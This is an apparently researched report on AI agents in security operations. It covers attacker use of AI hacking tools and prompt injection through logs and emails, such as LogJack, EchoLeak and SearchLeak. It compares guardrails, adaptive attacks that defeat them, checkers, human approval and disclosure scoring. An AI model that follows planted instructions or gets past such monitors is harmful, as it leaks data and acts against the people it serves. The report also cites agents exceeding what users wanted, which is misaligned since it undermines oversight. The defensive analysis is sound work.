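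AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published the address of a server the attacker used but didn't mention HexStrike or any other AI testing tool. Team Cymru, which analyses internet traffic, reports in *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* that this server was running CyberStrikeAI, an open-source testing platform that combines a model with more than 100 security tools. Team Cymru also saw the server contacting FortiGate devices.

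Assured (2026) adds that the attacker was using HexStrike in December 2025. Within eight weeks, the attacker had replaced it with a custom system called ARXON, which used models such as DeepSeek and Claude to generate attack plans.

A real intruder therefore had both HexStrike and CyberStrikeAI. Neither account shows what the tools contributed to a particular break-in, and password guessing can be done without an AI model. HexStrike was reportedly used in December, before the period covered by AWS's count. Team Cymru last saw CyberStrikeAI on the server on 30 January, almost three weeks before the campaign ended.

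Team Cymru found 21 IP addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February and expects the tool's use to grow quickly. Published reports link only one of the 21 to the FortiGate campaign, and some of the others may belong to legitimate security testers. Team Cymru worries that Chinese state groups will adopt the tool, because its developer seems to have ties to organisations that work with China's security ministry. The attacker in the FortiGate campaign, however, spoke Russian and had no known link to any state.

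Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws partly on investigations of real intrusions. According to SecurityBrief UK's summary of the report, attackers use tools such as HexStrike and Strix to survey targets and look for weaknesses. In one case, a China-linked group used AI agents to probe a Japanese technology company, though this isn't a confirmed break-in.

Intruders can also operate without specialised testing tools. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that several criminal operations relied on Claude Code, a general coding agent, in campaigns that lasted weeks. A rule covering only products sold for penetration testing would not have applied to the use of Claude Code in these campaigns.

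### Stolen accounts and dishonest employees

An attacker who gets into an employee's account still has to learn where the company keeps its valuable files and which colleagues have access to them. They can find this out by asking a workplace AI assistant a few questions. A dishonest employee can do the same without stealing an account.

Michael Bargury, who co-founded the security company Zenity after leaving Microsoft, showed at Black Hat in 2024 how attackers could misuse Microsoft 365 Copilot. Zenity's *Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) announced LOLCopilot, a tool for authorised testers that worked with the default settings in any organisation that had Copilot. According to Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024), the tool could access internal emails, draft new ones in the account owner's style and send them in bulk. Colleagues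 would have little reason to distrust these emails, because they would come from the owner's account and sound like the owner.

To do this, the attacker first had to take over a user's account, according to a summary in the OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024). The OECD's monitor classed these conference demonstrations as an incident, so not all of its entries are real attacks. Many of the other demonstrations listed in Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) used prompt injection, which makes them closer to EchoLeak than to account misuse.

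Since then, vendors have added agents that can take actions and connectors that reach more systems, so a stolen account may let an attacker make changes as well as find information. In August 2025, CrowdStrike warned that attackers could hijack agents by compromising the identity of a person behind them. The warning is plausible, but CrowdStrike made it in a product announcement, without a test to support it.

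The evidence that a thief could use a security assistant this way is indirect. Bargury studied an office assistant, although the records a SOC assistant reads would be at least as useful to an intruder. In the FortiGate campaign, AWS saw the attacker give a commercial model a map of one victim's internal network, including working passwords, and ask how to break into more of the victim's systems. The attacker had to collect that information first. Someone logged in as an analyst could ask the company's own assistant for much of it, though probably not the passwords.

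Vendors mainly address this with logging. If the assistant records every question and the account that asked it, investigators can reconstruct what a thief learned. Catching the thief in time is harder, because legitimate analysts also ask about vulnerable servers every day. A monitor would need other signs, such as a login from an unusual place or questions unrelated to any open case.

CrowdStrike also sells monitoring for agents. In September 2026, it said it would show customers which Codex agents were running in their company, who had deployed them and what they could access, and would detect unauthorised behaviour. This inventory could reveal an agent that an employee had set up without permission, but it would be less useful against a thief who asked an approved agent ordinary questions.

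### Identity checks and restricted models

AI companies can also limit who can use the models that are best at hacking. OpenAI, whose models several security vendors use, has done this in stages since February 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI introduced | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| February | Trusted Access for Cyber, which reduces restrictions on security work | Individuals who pass an identity check, and a limited set of organisations |
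| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with extra training for security work | Customers in the highest tiers of Trusted Access for Cyber |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer high-risk requests | Vetted members of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders |
| 1 September | Limits on the most advanced cyber features of its Astra model | A small group of testers at first, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow |

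OpenAI said the higher tiers were for users willing to authenticate themselves as defenders. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI planned to include thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

CrowdStrike was an early participant and announced its selection that April in *Frontier AI for Defenders* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* lists it with Cisco, IBM and Sophos among the companies in the expanded Daybreak programme, which are to use the models to protect their own customers. The Next Web's *CrowdStrike put OpenAI in the product and Anthropic at the checkout* reports that CrowdStrike will run GPT-5.6-Cyber inside a harness it built for security work. CrowdStrike also restricts access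 to its own attack and defence models when it offers them outside its platform, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Astra vs. CrowdStrike SafeMind*.

These arrangements are vulnerable to stolen accounts too. An identity check establishes who opened an account, but not who is using it months later. An intruder who takes over an approved analyst's account may get a model that refuses fewer requests than the public version. When a vendor puts such a model into its product, OpenAI also depends on that vendor to control which customers and employees can use it. Approved users therefore need closer monitoring than the public, even though they have passed more checks.

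The limits on Astra are stricter because OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates its cyber abilities as "Critical", a rating OpenAI had never given a model before. OpenAI believes that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The version for general release refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

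Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026) reports that the testers with full access include the US government and companies in the trusted access programme. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so outsiders can't judge how it chose them. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the selection, because it treats sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

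### The cost to defenders

Defenders often need to ask AI models for the same things as attackers. Someone checking whether a patch works may need a program that exploits the flaw, and a model that refuses to write one blocks useful work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates from the leading models. A large vendor can negotiate access to a less-restricted model, but a small hospital's only security employee may not have time to apply. An attacker can avoid applying by using an open model, as Villager's users can with DeepSeek.

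OpenAI concedes that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop defensive work, and even tasks that don't seem related to security. It expected them to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. In tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't say how often Astra refused legitimate requests.

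The evidence for the benefits of special access also comes from companies that sell it. CrowdStrike says its work with restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI produced more than 2,400 vulnerability findings. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many findings were real and serious, or how many an ordinary model would have produced. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access for smaller defenders over six months, though they still have to apply. Local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers are among those who can register their interest.

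The FortiGate campaign provides evidence both for and against restricting the most advanced cyber features. The attacker used ordinary commercial models to break into hundreds of firewalls that had weak passwords, so restrictions would have prevented little of it. But AWS found that the attacker mostly failed against patched systems, and couldn't build custom exploits or repair ones that didn't work. Astra's advanced features could have helped with those tasks. Restricting them could protect companies that patch their systems and use strong passwords, at least until open models can do the same work.

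## Defences: filters, limited permissions and human approval

A company can defend against an attack through a log entry at several stages before it does harm. A filter can inspect the log line before the model reads it. Permissions limit what the agent can do, a checker or a person can review each action it proposes, and network rules can block outgoing data. Each defence covers only part of the attack. The filter inspects the planted text but can't predict what the agent will do with it, and an approver usually sees the proposed command without the log line that prompted it.

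### Guardrails on the way in

Security vendors sell guardrails mainly to protect AI systems that customers build or use for other work, though a SOC could also put one in front of its own agent. CrowdStrike released Falcon AIDR (AI Detection and Response) in December 2025. According to *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon AIDR to secure AI prompts* (Mitchell, 2025), the product monitors prompts, responses and agent actions, and blocks those that match known attacks or break company rules. CrowdStrike says it draws on a collection of more than 180 known injection techniques, but this figure doesn't measure how many attacks the product catches.

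Palo Alto Networks built Prisma AIRS 2.0 partly from technology it acquired when it bought Protect AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks introduces Prisma AIRS 2.0, Cortex Cloud 2.0 and AgentiX* (2025). Protect AI had also published classifiers that anyone can download, and researchers often test them. A poor result for those classifiers doesn't prove that Prisma AIRS has the same weakness, since it may use different models.

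Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Google's Model Armor are services that developers call to check text. Shah ran both, along with a Protect AI classifier, on every tool result in the LogJack tests. Of the 32 attack texts, Prompt Shield detected one, which was openly worded as an override of the system. Model Armor detected none, and Protect AI's classifier detected one but also flagged a harmless control. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail doesn't inspect tool results, so it could not detect any of the attacks.

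The same guardrails caught the same texts when Shah removed the log formatting. He thinks timestamps, service names and error traces make a planted command look like routine operations. He doesn't publish counts for the texts on their own, so the size of the difference is unclear. *MUZZLE* (2026) found a similar pattern with agents that browse the web. Several guardrails detected more injections when they received only the planted text (up to 60%) than when they received the whole page. A SOC product could scan each log field separately, although that would miss instructions that an attacker split across several entries.

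### Detection rates and false alarms

A guardrail's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured both for 15 detectors by running them on the results that tools return to an agent. These results came from two simulated environments, AgentDojo (office, travel and banking tasks) and τ-bench (customer service). To get text that was certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a model and recorded the results. He then planted attacks in the data and ran the same calls again.

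The table shows five of the detectors. The first two columns of figures show how each detector handled harmless AgentDojo results at its default setting. A task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of that task's results. The other columns show how many attacks each detector caught when Liu adjusted it to flag only 1% of harmless text. BIPIA is an older test set of emails, tables and code.

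| Detector | False alarms | Tasks stopped | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

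PIGuard did very well on BIPIA but was almost useless on AgentDojo, so a buyer who saw only the BIPIA results would overrate it. At its default setting, it gave its highest AgentDojo score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. Liu found more than 1,000 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. He found no attack text from AgentDojo or τ-bench in Horizon-Labs's training data, but its developers had trained it on instructions planted in tool results. Detectors apparently work best on text laid out like their training data, which fits Shah's finding about log formatting.

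Liu's figures slightly favour the detectors, because he set the 1% threshold on the same harmless text he used for the test. He also used only fixed attacks, and he tested no commercial services, so his results can't be used to rank Falcon AIDR or Prisma AIRS. Neither simulated environment contains security logs. False alarms could easily be more common in those logs, because they normally include real attack commands.

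Even the best of these detectors may not work well in other fields. *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions* (2026) tested eleven guardrails on legal contracts and judged none of them usable. Some flagged nearly every contract and others almost none, and no guardrail was clearly better than a simple list of text patterns. Horizon-Labs was best at telling altered contracts from the originals, but it mostly detected that someone had edited the contract, not that the edit was hostile. The second version of Protect AI's guardrail raised over ten times as many false alarms as the first.

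Even a low false alarm rate can be a burden. If an agent reads 20 tool results for each of 1,000 alerts a day, a guardrail with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag 200 results every day. Large general models can also serve as detectors, but *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest false alarm rate of the leading models tested, still flagged about 4% to 5% of harmless web pages. At that rate, it would wrongly flag at least 750 results a day in this example.

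There is a good argument for running a separate check for attacks, because a model may catch in that check what it misses during a task. In 74% of the cases in the BrowseSafe++ tests where a model followed a planted instruction during a task, the same model recognised the page as an attack when asked only to look for attacks.

### Attackers who adjust to the filter

Tests that use fixed attacks overstate the strength of any defence that depends on a model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack success rate against two defences that change only the prompt rose from about 1% to above 95%.

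Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power who could see how the system responded. As with Canale's attacker, an outsider would get less feedback from a real SOC but could practise elsewhere first, so a buyer should treat the detection rates above as upper limits.

Filtering a model's output is easier when the filter can be told exactly what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets and learned from each failure. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was ordinary code that checked each reply before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, the test involved a few known secrets. A SOC can search replies for its own access keys, but it can't list in advance every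 detail of an investigation that would help an intruder. Such a filter also can't detect when a summary leaves out an attack.

### Limiting tools, data and network access

Some defences work even if nobody recognises the attack. Shah argues that a debugging agent that can only read logs can't be used to widen permissions or run an attacker's program, whatever the logs contain. He didn't test this, but it follows from the design as long as the tools really are read-only. Splunk's flaw with forbidden commands inside sub-searches shows why that should be checked. Removing the tools is also more reliable than telling the agent not to use them, since Llama sometimes ran planted commands in Shah's tests despite that instruction.

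Restricting an agent to read-only access slows the response to an attack. If endpoint software detects ransomware at three in the morning, the agent can report it accurately, but the malware can keep spreading until a person disconnects the machine. A company could let the agent disconnect machines but not change accounts or run free-form commands. An attacker might then trick the agent into disconnecting the wrong laptop, but reconnecting a laptop is easier than recovering a stolen administrator account.

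Limits on data work in a similar way. *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. The guidance recommends applying the user's permissions when the software fetches records, as Splunk's MCP server does, because an attacker may persuade the model to ignore an instruction to withhold them. It also advises against letting one agent meet all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

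Outside communication is usually the easiest of the three for a SOC to restrict, for example by letting the agent reach only the company's own systems and its model provider. EchoLeak and SearchLeak each got around a similar restriction through an approved service, so every permitted destination needs checking.

Blocking traffic also interferes with investigations, because analysts often look up suspicious addresses and files on outside sites. Each of these sites needs an exception, through which data could leave. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the same problem with sandboxes, which need new settings for each new capability and lose their isolation when a task needs the network.

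### Checking commands before they run

An agent can keep powerful tools if a checker examines each use of them. Shah suggests approving reads automatically, asking a person to approve changes, and blocking commands that alter permissions or open a general command line. He reports, without giving figures, that checking commands partly succeeded where scanning the logs failed, because dangerous commands contain recognisable patterns.

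Anthropic publishes figures for Claude Code's auto-mode, in which a model checks the agent's actions. The checker is given the user's requests and the tool calls the agent is about to make. Anthropic withholds the tool results so that text planted in a file or log can't reach the checker directly. A separate filter scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if they look suspicious.

The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

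That kind of mistake would matter in a SOC. A triage agent that starts work when an alert arrives may have only standing instructions, such as "contain compromised machines", and no request from an analyst. Almost any containment could appear to fit those instructions. Anthropic also concedes that, without the tool results, the checker can't tell whether the agent found the name of a job in a search or made it up. A checker in a SOC would receive a request to block an address but not the evidence against that address, so it might approve blocking the company's own gateway unless a rule protected the gateway.

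Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto-mode, in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. But an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same models without permission checks, so the test provides little evidence of how well the checker works. The Friendly Fire files also got a program past auto-mode in July, so the test result doesn't show that auto-mode stops all attacks.

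### Separating untrusted text from decisions

Beyond checking single actions, designers can arrange an agent so that planted text never reaches the part that chooses them. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a strict rule. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs, given here with examples from a SOC:

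- Action selector: the model turns an analyst's request into one of a few fixed actions and never reads the results. An analyst could use it to open the right dashboard, but it couldn't investigate anything.
- Plan then execute: the model chooses all its steps before it reads any logs. A planted instruction can't add a step, though it can change the contents of a report that the plan already includes.
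- Map-reduce: a separate model with no tools reads each alert and returns only a label, which ordinary software then counts or sorts. A malicious alert can get itself labelled harmless but can't affect how the others are labelled.
- Dual model: one model plans and uses tools, while a second model without tools reads the untrusted text. The second model might extract an address from an email and store it under a placeholder, which the planner can pass to a tool without ever seeing what it contains.
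- Code then execute: the model writes a complete program for the task before any untrusted text arrives, and the program handles that text as data.
- Context minimisation: the software removes the user's request from the prompt once it has served its purpose, so a malicious request can't influence the final answer.

These designs protect more reliably than a filter because they don't depend on how convincing the planted text is. They also make an agent much less useful for investigation, because the result of one search can no longer freely guide the next. A fixed plan can cover routine cases, such as checking a reported email, but unusual intrusions rarely fit a plan written beforehand.

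The protection also works better for actions than for conclusions. Even with the strictest separation, a model has to read a suspicious log to judge it, and a false claim in the log can still lead to the wrong label. If software closes every alert labelled "harmless", an attacker can trigger that consequential action by causing one wrong label. A SOC that uses map-reduce would have to use the label only to set the order in which people read alerts, or require other evidence before closing one.

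### What human approval catches

Vendors often present human approval as the final safeguard. Anthropic's users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for safe commands, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and, in each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto-mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

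Anthropic was deciding whether to make auto-mode the default and had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs, so a security analyst might be more careful. Still, the difference is very large, and reviewers would have to be much more attentive to close it.

Yan (2026) got a better result in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, in which 113 people who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant. The assistant attempted 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that did. It probably helped that the descriptions were in plain language, there were few requests, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted.

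Asking people for approval less often doesn't guarantee that they pay closer attention. Yan also tested two ways of reducing requests. When a model handled the safe actions and people reviewed only the other ten, they blocked 53.9% of the unwanted ones. When people set their own rules in advance, the average number of requests fell from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Most had chosen "ask me" as their rule and then approved the action when asked.

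The wording of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the request didn't explain what the command would do (some reports had both problems). A request to run a setup script, for instance, doesn't show what the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products show the command on a single line and little else.

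### The review load at 1,000 alerts a day

Suppose a triage agent handles 1,000 alerts a day, some of which lead to a change that a person must approve. A careful review takes three minutes, but the company has one analyst available for two hours. The analyst catches 60% of malicious proposals among the first 50 requests of the day and 20% after that. These numbers are illustrative, though the decline has roughly the same shape as the one in Anthropic's study.

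| Share needing approval | Requests a day | Time for careful review | Time available per request | Malicious proposals caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 2.5 hours | 144 seconds | 60% |
| 20% | 200 | 10 hours | 36 seconds | 30% |
| 50% | 500 | 25 hours | 14 seconds | 24% |

The last column assumes that a malicious proposal is equally likely to arrive at any point in the day. Requiring approval for more actions then halves the protection for the most dangerous actions, because they are mixed in with hundreds of routine requests. An attacker could make this worse by setting off harmless alerts first, so that the malicious proposal reaches a tired analyst. The company could hire more analysts, but at 20% it would already need more than one full-time person to approve the agent's work.

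Human approval is better reserved for a few actions that are hard to undo, with fixed limits for the rest. Asking users to approve a whole plan may also help, since Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. However, they may reject plans because they want the work done differently, so the higher rate isn't evidence that they would notice a malicious step.

Analysts may also approve requests without really agreeing to them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A product that treats 50 past approvals as permission for the next action could therefore take an action that the analyst wouldn't knowingly accept.

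### Do several weak layers make a strong one?

Vendors often answer these weaknesses by recommending several layers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. If layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$, and the layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is

$$P=\prod_i m_i$$

Three layers that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 0.8% if their misses were independent. They aren't independent if some attacks are harder for every layer to catch. Suppose 80% of attacks are easy and each layer misses 5% of those, while the other 20% are hard and each layer misses 80% of those. Each layer still misses 20% overall. But even if misses are independent within each group, about 10% of attacks now get past all three layers, roughly 13 times as many as before, and an attacker who uses only hard attacks succeeds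 51% of the time.

The layers in this example fail together only because some attacks are hard for all of them. Engineers have known about this effect for decades, and *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) credits Eckhardt and Lee with showing it for independently written versions of the same program. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found something similar in defences against jailbreaks. The strongest correlation between two safeguards' failures was 0.646, but only 0.026 above the study's baseline, which suggests that the two shared little beyond difficulty with the same requests.

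Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers gives a rough estimate of how much human approval adds to auto-mode. Auto-mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers had been as likely to catch these as any other dangerous command, they would have caught about 16, but they caught six. Using both would have missed 110 commands, so human approval added very little. A careful security analyst might do better, but would probably also struggle with the commands that auto-mode finds hardest.

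Anthropic argues that its input filter and its command checker reinforce each other because the checker never receives the planted text. This removes one way for them to fail together, but a false claim like the one in Friendly Fire can get past both, since neither the text nor the resulting action looks out of place. A limit on permissions is less likely to fail along with the other layers, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of the text.

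A vendor can measure the overlap directly. Shah's guardrails recorded their verdicts without blocking anything, so every attack reached every guardrail. A vendor could test all its layers this way, including the human reviewers, and publish how many attacks got past all of them.

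## How flaws are reported, scored and fixed, and who finds them

Most companies cannot test a security agent thoroughly themselves, so they depend on researchers to find flaws, on the vendor to fix them, and on public notices to learn what changed. Researchers and software companies developed this system for ordinary bugs, and parts of it work poorly for AI products.

### From a private report to a public record

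SearchLeak, the one-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, was handled in the usual way. Varonis reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. Microsoft, which can assign CVE numbers to flaws in its own products, published the CVE record on 4 June 2026. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds scores and product details to CVE records, entered its own score on 8 June. Varonis explained the attack on 15 June.

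For those eleven days, outsiders had little more than one sentence, which described a command injection that let an attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft had used the same sentence in March for another Copilot flaw. Even such a brief record is better than none, and Microsoft says it issues these records for transparency.

Failing to disclose a flaw is riskier when customers run the software themselves. Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid bug bounties for reports of Comment and Control, an attack that stole credentials through AI agents on GitHub. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of them assigned a CVE or published an advisory. A project whose automated job was set to use an older version of the agent would have kept running the flawed version without any warning.

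The payments were small. ThreatCluster's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* lists $100 from Anthropic and $1,337 from Google. GitHub paid $500 after first calling the problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Anthropic also raised its severity score for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 and updated the security advice in its documentation, but customers would have had to reread that page to notice the new advice.

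Anthropic assigned a CVE after Novee reported flaws in Claude Code. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* lists "multiple patches" for the product but only that one CVE.

Many companies use scanners that look for known flaws by CVE number, so a flaw without one can go undetected. Scanners can also miss flaws that have a CVE. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* counted 50 CVEs for Claude, found evidence that three had been exploited, and checked whether three scanners covered those three. Coverage was 44%, which is consistent with four of the nine possible pairs of flaw and scanner. It was 22% for Hugging Face and 100% for Langflow, a tool for building agents.

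### Flaws that nobody can point to in the code

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a problem in a component that results from an exploitable weakness and harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Splunk's missing permission checks easily fit this definition. A programmer can find where a check belongs, add it, and confirm that the forbidden request now fails.

When a model treats a false claim in a log as true, the flaw is harder to fit into existing systems for reporting and scoring. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that data shapes a machine learning model, whereas a programmer writes the logic of ordinary software. The model's vulnerabilities are therefore often harder to pinpoint, though they can be easy to exploit.

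The model's behaviour can also vary between runs. Suppose a planted text works in one run out of ten. An employee who tries it ten times to check the report has about a 35% chance of never seeing it work, and may reject a genuine finding. (GitHub's failure to reproduce Comment and Control could have had another cause.) A researcher can help by reporting how often the attack works instead of one successful conversation, as Shah did in the LogJack tests.

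Repairs are hard to confirm by testing, because a flaw that never appears in the tests may still occur at a low rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of Shah's planted commands in 160 trials, but the paper's margin of error allows a true rate of up to 2.3%. An attacker who can send thousands of log entries might succeed even at a rate that low.

Some findings affect several companies. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes jailbreaks that work for any request as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Friendly Fire, which worked on both Claude Code and Codex, raises a similar problem.

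Incident records show the mismatch too. The OWASP GenAI Security Project publishes a quarterly round-up of attacks and disclosures. Many of the risks in the edition covering 1 January to 11 April 2026 came from bad settings, excessive permissions and design flaws rather than traditional software bugs, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*. One case involved an agent on Google Cloud whose default permissions could let it extract credentials and reach other resources. Such permissions can be dangerous even when every permission check works as designed.

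OWASP calls that edition non-exhaustive, and the next one contains only six selected cases, so counting the cases with CVEs wouldn't show how many AI flaws lack CVEs. The edition for July to September gives CVE references "where available".

### What vendors accept as a vulnerability

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% provided no channel for reporting flaws. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. A researcher who finds a prompt injection in a product from one of the other vendors has to guess whether the vendor will treat it as a security flaw.

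Shah reported to Google that its Model Armor missed his attack texts. Google replied that bypasses of safety guardrails in its AI products were out of scope, "regardless of how serious, creative, or easy the exploit is." Shah also filed a report with Microsoft about its Prompt Shield, but the paper doesn't mention a reply.

Google's position makes some sense, because a guardrail built on a model will always miss some texts, and a company that paid for each one could receive reports without end. Shah also used his own harness, so he hadn't shown that an attacker could take over a Google product. When researchers did show that with Gemini CLI, Google paid for one report and gave another the maximum severity score. Google seems to treat a text that gets past a filter as expected behaviour, and an agent that leaks its credentials as a vulnerability.

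But developers call Model Armor to catch such texts. If it misses every attack hidden in a log, a SOC that relies on it needs to know, even if Google doesn't consider the miss a bug. Google could decline to pay for bypasses but still record them and publish detection rates for different kinds of text. In its reply, Google made no exception even for a weakness that affects a whole category of text, such as anything formatted as a log.

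The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC are more open to such reports. In AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*, they explored how far ordinary cyber security methods could help with AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies thought OpenAI's and Anthropic's new bounty programmes for bypasses could be useful. About a year later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, still found that researchers lacked a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. They also say that companies can usually implement a fix once they know, which would be a good reason to accept the reports.

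The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* describes programmes under strain from the number of bugs that AI tools now find. In a single week, Microsoft paid out a record $20 million, Apple limited how many bugs each researcher could file, and Google changed its bounty prices. Vendors may have less time for each report as a result, and one that takes ten runs to confirm is likely to do badly.

### SearchLeak's two scores

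Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft gave SearchLeak a CVSS score of 6.5, which counts as medium, and the NVD gave it 7.5, which counts as high. CVSS measures how severe a flaw is from its technical properties, and doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to use it. For this flaw, version 3.1 of the system gives

$$\text{score}=6.42\times0.56+8.22\times0.85\times0.77\times0.85\times U$$

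rounded up to one decimal place. The first part measures the harm, with 0.56 standing for a serious loss of confidentiality and no other damage. The second part measures how easy the attack is. Its three fixed values mean that the attack works over a network, needs no unusual conditions and needs no login. $U$ is 0.62 if the victim has to do something and 0.85 if not. The total is 6.43 with an action by the victim and 7.48 without one, which round up to 6.5 and 7.5.

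Microsoft's score of 6.5 follows the rules closely, because CVSS counts clicking a link as an action by the victim. The NVD gave the flaw 7.5, assessing it as needing no such action. Its analyst did so a week before Varonis explained the attack, and Microsoft's one-sentence description doesn't mention a click, so both scores were defensible on 8 June. Once Varonis had published, 6.5 was the better application of the rules. However, 7.5 may be closer to how worried a customer should have been, since someone in a large company will probably click a link to a genuine Microsoft address.

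The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* disputes that the scores ever differed, saying both records showed 6.5. But the change history contains both versions. The article may have relied on Microsoft's score, which stayed in the record after the NVD added its own.

The table compares SearchLeak with two other Copilot flaws from 2026, including one that Microsoft disclosed in May. Microsoft gave all three the same rating for harm.

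| Flaw | Published | Unusual conditions needed | Victim must act | Microsoft's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-24299 | 19 March | Yes | Yes | 5.3 |
| CVE-2026-26164 | 7 May | No | No | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-42824 (SearchLeak) | 4 June | No | Yes | 6.5 |

All three records have the same title, and the two with the lower scores have identical descriptions. Outsiders can therefore check Microsoft's calculation of the scores, but not the judgements behind it unless whoever found the flaw publishes the details.

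Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical", the highest rating on its own separate scale, as Varonis accurately reported. TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool* reported this as "10/10 critical" and told readers to patch, although Microsoft had already fixed the flaw. A site that tracks CVEs lists a public exploit for SearchLeak, but the link leads to an archive of technology newsletters.

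CVSS has no metric value for an attack that works in only some runs. Its base score also does not reflect whether a particular customer's agent can only read logs or can also change accounts, although customers can adjust the score for their own systems. OWASP is working on a scoring system for AI that extends the newer CVSS 4.0. AI Era's *OWASP* dates version 0.8 of that system to 19 March 2026.

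### Paying for each bypass

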